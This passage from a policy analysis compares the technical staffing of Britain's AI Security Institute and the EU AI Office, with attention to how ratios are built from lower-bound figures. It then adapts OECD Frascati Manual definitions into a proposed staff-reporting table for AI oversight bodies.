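| Date | British institute | EU AI Office | Ratio | Main problem |
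|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Over 150, everyone | About 30, on the AI Act | 5 | Whole body against part of one |
| December 2024 | Over 150, everyone | About 85, everyone | 1.8 | Many of the 85 don't supervise AI |
| August–September 2025 | Around 250, everyone | More than 125, everyone | 2 | The same |
| 2024–2025 | About 90 technical staff | 27 technology specialists recruited | 3.3 | A stock against a flow |
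| 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | Most of "over 40" in the safety unit | None | Two lower bounds |

The ratio of 2 for 2025 is the best comparison, because both figures cover whole bodies at nearly the same time. The ratio of initial funding is similar, at about 2.5 to 1 in dollars. Transformer cites figures from the Centre for Future Generations of £100 million for the British institute and €46.5 million for the AI Office.

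The ratio of 3.3 is much less reliable. The count of 27 recruits omits technical staff who joined by another route and includes any who had left by the following summer. If the AI Office had the same share of technical staff as the British institute (36 per cent), it had about 45 technical staff, and the ratio was 2. If more than half of its staff were technical, the ratio was at most 1.4.

Old figures can also distort a comparison. The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, from October 2026, gives the AI Office around 125 staff, months after the Commission had told Parliament that the office had more than 140. Dividing the British figure of 250 by 125 again gives a ratio of 2. Using the August count of about 145 gives 1.7, and the 250 was itself more than a year old by then.

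### In defence of Voss

Voss had good reason not to use the figure of 85, because many of the people counted promote AI rather than supervise it. Managing robotics grants, for example, doesn't make a language model safer. Voss pointed out that the British institute works only on advanced AI.

His figure of 30 may even overstate how many people the EU had supervising advanced models. The AI Act also bans certain uses of AI, and the Commission was consulting on those bans at the time, so some of the 30 may have been working on them instead.

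The weaker part of his calculation is the 150. It includes the British institute's managers, recruiters and finance staff, while the 30 probably relied on managers and assistants elsewhere in the AI Office. If ten of the other 55 people there supported the AI Act team, the ratio falls to 3.75 (150 ÷ 40). If 20 of the British staff also mainly ran grants and partnerships, it falls to 3.25 (130 ÷ 40). Both adjustments are guesses, but a fair ratio for December 2024 was probably between 3 and 4. Voss was right that Britain had far more people doing this work, but he overstated the difference.

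With later figures, the same comparison gives a ratio of about 3.5 if we divide the British total of 250 by the 71 people in the AI Office's two enforcement units. Those counts are almost a year apart.

### Dividing one lower bound by another

"Over 150" and "more than 125" are lower bounds, which affects how to read a ratio of the British figure to the EU figure. If only the British figure is a lower bound, the true ratio is at least the calculated one. If only the EU figure is, the true ratio is at most the calculated one. If both are, the true ratio could be higher or lower.

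The 2026 figures are hard to compare because they give only minimums. Britain's AI Security Institute has "over 100" technical staff, and Virkkunen's figure for the safety unit is a majority of "over 40". The smallest numbers that fit are 101 and 21, a ratio of 4.8. But 110 and 40 would also fit, with a ratio of 2.75, and so would 180 and 21, with a ratio of 8.6.

The total headcount of the EU's safety unit sets an upper bound on its technical staff. Journalists counted 36 or 37 people in the unit at the end of July, so the British institute, with 101 technical staff, has at least 2.7 times as many (101 ÷ 37). If Virkkunen's count of "over 40" is right instead, and means 49 at most, the minimum is about 2.1 times.

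This holds only for the safety unit. The EU also has technical staff in the AI Office's other units, in the Commission's cybersecurity unit and at ENISA, and the British figure covers a whole institute. The only firm upper bound on the AI Office's technical staff is its total staff of about 145, which gives a minimum ratio of British to AI Office technical staff of 0.7. The published figures therefore don't rule out that the AI Office has more technical staff than the British institute, although that is unlikely under any definition both would accept.

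### Differences that remain after matching definitions

Even if both bodies counted technical staff in the same way on the same day, a ratio of the two counts would compare people with different jobs.

The AI Office has to build cases that can survive in court. According to Mondaq, a formal request for information to a model's developer must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline and the possible fines. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself. It may eventually fine the company or order it to restrict or recall the model. Companies facing these measures hire good lawyers, so the office needs good lawyers too. If a regulator and a testing institute each employ 40 people and the regulator needs 15 of them for legal work, it has 25 left for everything else. Comparing total staff then overstates the regulator's testing capacity,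 while comparing only technical staff leaves out the lawyers who give its test results legal force.

The British institute does some work that the AI Office mostly doesn't. It researches how to control AI systems that don't behave as intended, and how AI systems might influence people. It also publishes testing software, including Inspect, for other researchers to build on. The AI Office could use Inspect without hiring anyone, in which case some British staff would be doing work that also helps the AI Office.

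Access to models can matter more than either count. The New Indian Express reports that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export control orders. Doubling the number of evaluators would not have shortened that wait. The British institute says it gets leading models before their release.

Secrecy may make published figures too low, because they can leave out cyber specialists on loan from the intelligence services. If an institute reported 100 technical staff but left out 15 such specialists, the true number would be 115. A shared definition cannot fix this unless the institute at least says whether it has left anyone out.

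The word "technical" is also ambiguous when an oversight body is compared with the companies it watches. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the job title "member of technical staff", which can cover a researcher who trains models and an engineer who builds the payment page. Suppose a developer has 2,000 technical staff, of whom 300 train or test models, and a regulator has 20 evaluators. The regulator is outnumbered 100 to 1 if all the developer's technical staff are relevant, or 15 to 1 if only those who train or test models are.

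### How statisticians count researchers

Statisticians have dealt with similar problems since 1963, when national experts met in Frascati, Italy, to agree on how to survey research and development. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* is the seventh edition of the resulting guidelines. Statistical offices around the world use it, including many outside the OECD.

The manual defines internal personnel as people an organisation employs. External personnel work on the organisation's research projects under its management but are self-employed or have another employer. A contract agent at the AI Office would be internal, although the Commission's budget calls contract agents "external personnel". A researcher on loan from a university that still pays her would be external.

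The manual doesn't count workers when an organisation buys research. It treats a contract as a purchase if a staffing agency can replace a worker without asking the organisation. FAR.AI's weapons-risk contract with the AI Office would probably count as a purchase, unless the office chose the individual specialists and directed their work. The money would still appear in the statistics as spending.

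The manual then sorts people by what they do. It warns against relying only on job titles, degrees, seniority or type of contract, and uses these groups:

- Researchers create new knowledge. Managers who plan the scientific side of the work belong here too.
- Technicians carry out scientific and technical tasks, normally under a researcher's supervision.
- Other supporting staff include administrators, and lawyers who directly support a research project.

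Under the manual's definitions, most of the British institute's technical staff would be researchers and the rest technicians, so "technician" doesn't mean the same as "technical staff". The two groups overlap, since running tests is a typical task of both. An evaluator who designs a new test for dangerous biological knowledge is clearly a researcher, while one who runs a standard set of questions under someone else's direction is probably a technician, even with a doctorate.

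For comparisons between countries, the OECD recommends full-time equivalents based on the hours people actually spend on research. Someone who works 40 per cent of full time, spends 60 per cent of that on research and stays for half the year counts as 0.12 (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5). Headcounts are mainly used to describe the workforce, for example by age or qualification. The OECD prefers to take them on one fixed date, because a count of everyone who worked during the year can include people twice.

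Both counts generally exclude people who spend less than a tenth of a full-time year, or about 20 working days, on research. A member of the AI Office's Scientific Panel who spent two weeks a year on its work would therefore not be counted.

The manual also supports part of Voss's argument. Under its definitions, government staff who only assess or administer research grants don't count as research personnel, which would exclude the British institute's grant managers and many people in the AI Office's funding units.

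### A reporting table for oversight bodies

The manual can't be applied to a regulator unchanged, because investigating a company isn't research. The table below keeps the manual's main distinctions and adds a row for enforcement and one for other work on AI. The table is this report's own, not an OECD form, and its numbers describe an imaginary regulator.

| Task | Employees, headcount on 31 December | Employees, FTE over the year | External people, headcount on 31 December | External people, FTE over the year |
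|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing model tests and judging the results | 12 | 9.0 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Building, running and securing the test systems | 9 | 6.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Investigating companies and applying the law | 24 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other work on AI, such as grants and promotion | 10 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Management and support | 8 | 6.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Everyone, counted once** | **55** | **49.0** | **6** | **4.0** |

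Each row counts everyone who spends at least a tenth of a full-time year on that task. A person with two tasks can therefore appear twice, so the employee headcounts in the rows add up to 63 although the regulator has 55 employees. The FTE figures avoid this double counting because each hour is assigned to only one task. Below the table, the regulator would report how many employees joined and left, and how much it spent on evaluations by outside companies.

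The first two rows replace "technical staff". Together they show 19 full-time equivalents of testing work, 3.5 of them from external people. A reader who counts only test designers as technical can use the first row alone, which gives 11.5.

Suppose a testing institute fills in the same table and reports 76 full-time equivalents in the first two rows, none for enforcement and 106 in total. It has four times the regulator's testing time (76 ÷ 19) and does no enforcement. The ratio of the totals is 2 (106 ÷ 53), which is a poor measure of how the two bodies differ on either task. Voss could have used the table to exclude the people who promote AI on the EU side and the grant managers on the British side, and his critics could have checked his calculation.

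The table doesn't include seniority. The OECD suggests four grades for government researchers, from research directors down to doctoral students and others in posts that don't require a doctorate. Adding these grades to the first row would show whether the 12 people who design tests are mostly senior or junior, but not whether they have frontier experience.

### Cost, exposure and relabelled jobs

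Collecting all this would take staff time. If each of the 55 employees keeps a diary for one week a quarter and spends half an hour on it each time, that takes 110 hours a year. Compiling the results might take another 80. The total is about a tenth of one full-time job, which seems reasonable for a body whose staff numbers come up in parliament.

The first year would cost more, and agencies where AI is a small part of the work would gain less from the effort. The OECD also warns that government institutions may not hold the data in the right form and may not care much about supplying it. It advises getting the agreement of the senior civil servant in charge beforehand. An agency unwilling to use diaries could publish only the headcounts, but it would lose the figures best suited to comparison.

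A more serious concern is that small numbers can identify staff even though the table contains no names. Leaving one number out may not help. If the regulator withheld the 0.5 in the bottom right, anyone could recover it by subtraction (4.0 − 2.5 − 1.0). To prevent this, the regulator would have to withhold a second number as well, round the figures or merge some rows.

A company under investigation could also learn from the table how few people can test its models. But newspapers have already reported that the AI Office's safety unit has about 36 people, so the table would tell developers little new about that unit. It also doesn't divide staff by type of risk. That breakdown would be far more revealing if, for example, it showed that only two people understood biological weapons. A body with staff on loan from the intelligence services could leave them out and say so, and readers would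 then know why its figure is a lower bound.

The hardest objection to answer is that managers would have a reason to relabel jobs, because politicians ask specifically for technical staff. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, did so in The New Indian Express. New job titles would not change the table, because it classifies jobs by task, but managers could overstate how technical the tasks are. For example, they might describe a policy adviser who comments on a test plan as someone who designs tests.

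There seems to be no public evidence that an AI oversight body has done this. The OECD notes that some government institutions report that all their staff do research, full-time or nearly so. It doesn't say how many do, and some may report this because it is easier than asking each member of staff.

The table discourages this a little, because hours added to one row have to come out of another. A regulator that reports five lawyers' hours under testing will look weaker at enforcement, and members of parliament may ask why. The deterrent is weaker for a testing institute, which can take the hours from its management and support row, where few people will object to a low figure.

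Outside checks would work better. An auditor could pick ten people at random from the first two rows and ask what they did last month. If a fifth of the people in a large testing team didn't belong there, the auditor would have about an 89 per cent chance of picking at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The auditor would need to know enough about model testing to recognise a wrong answer.
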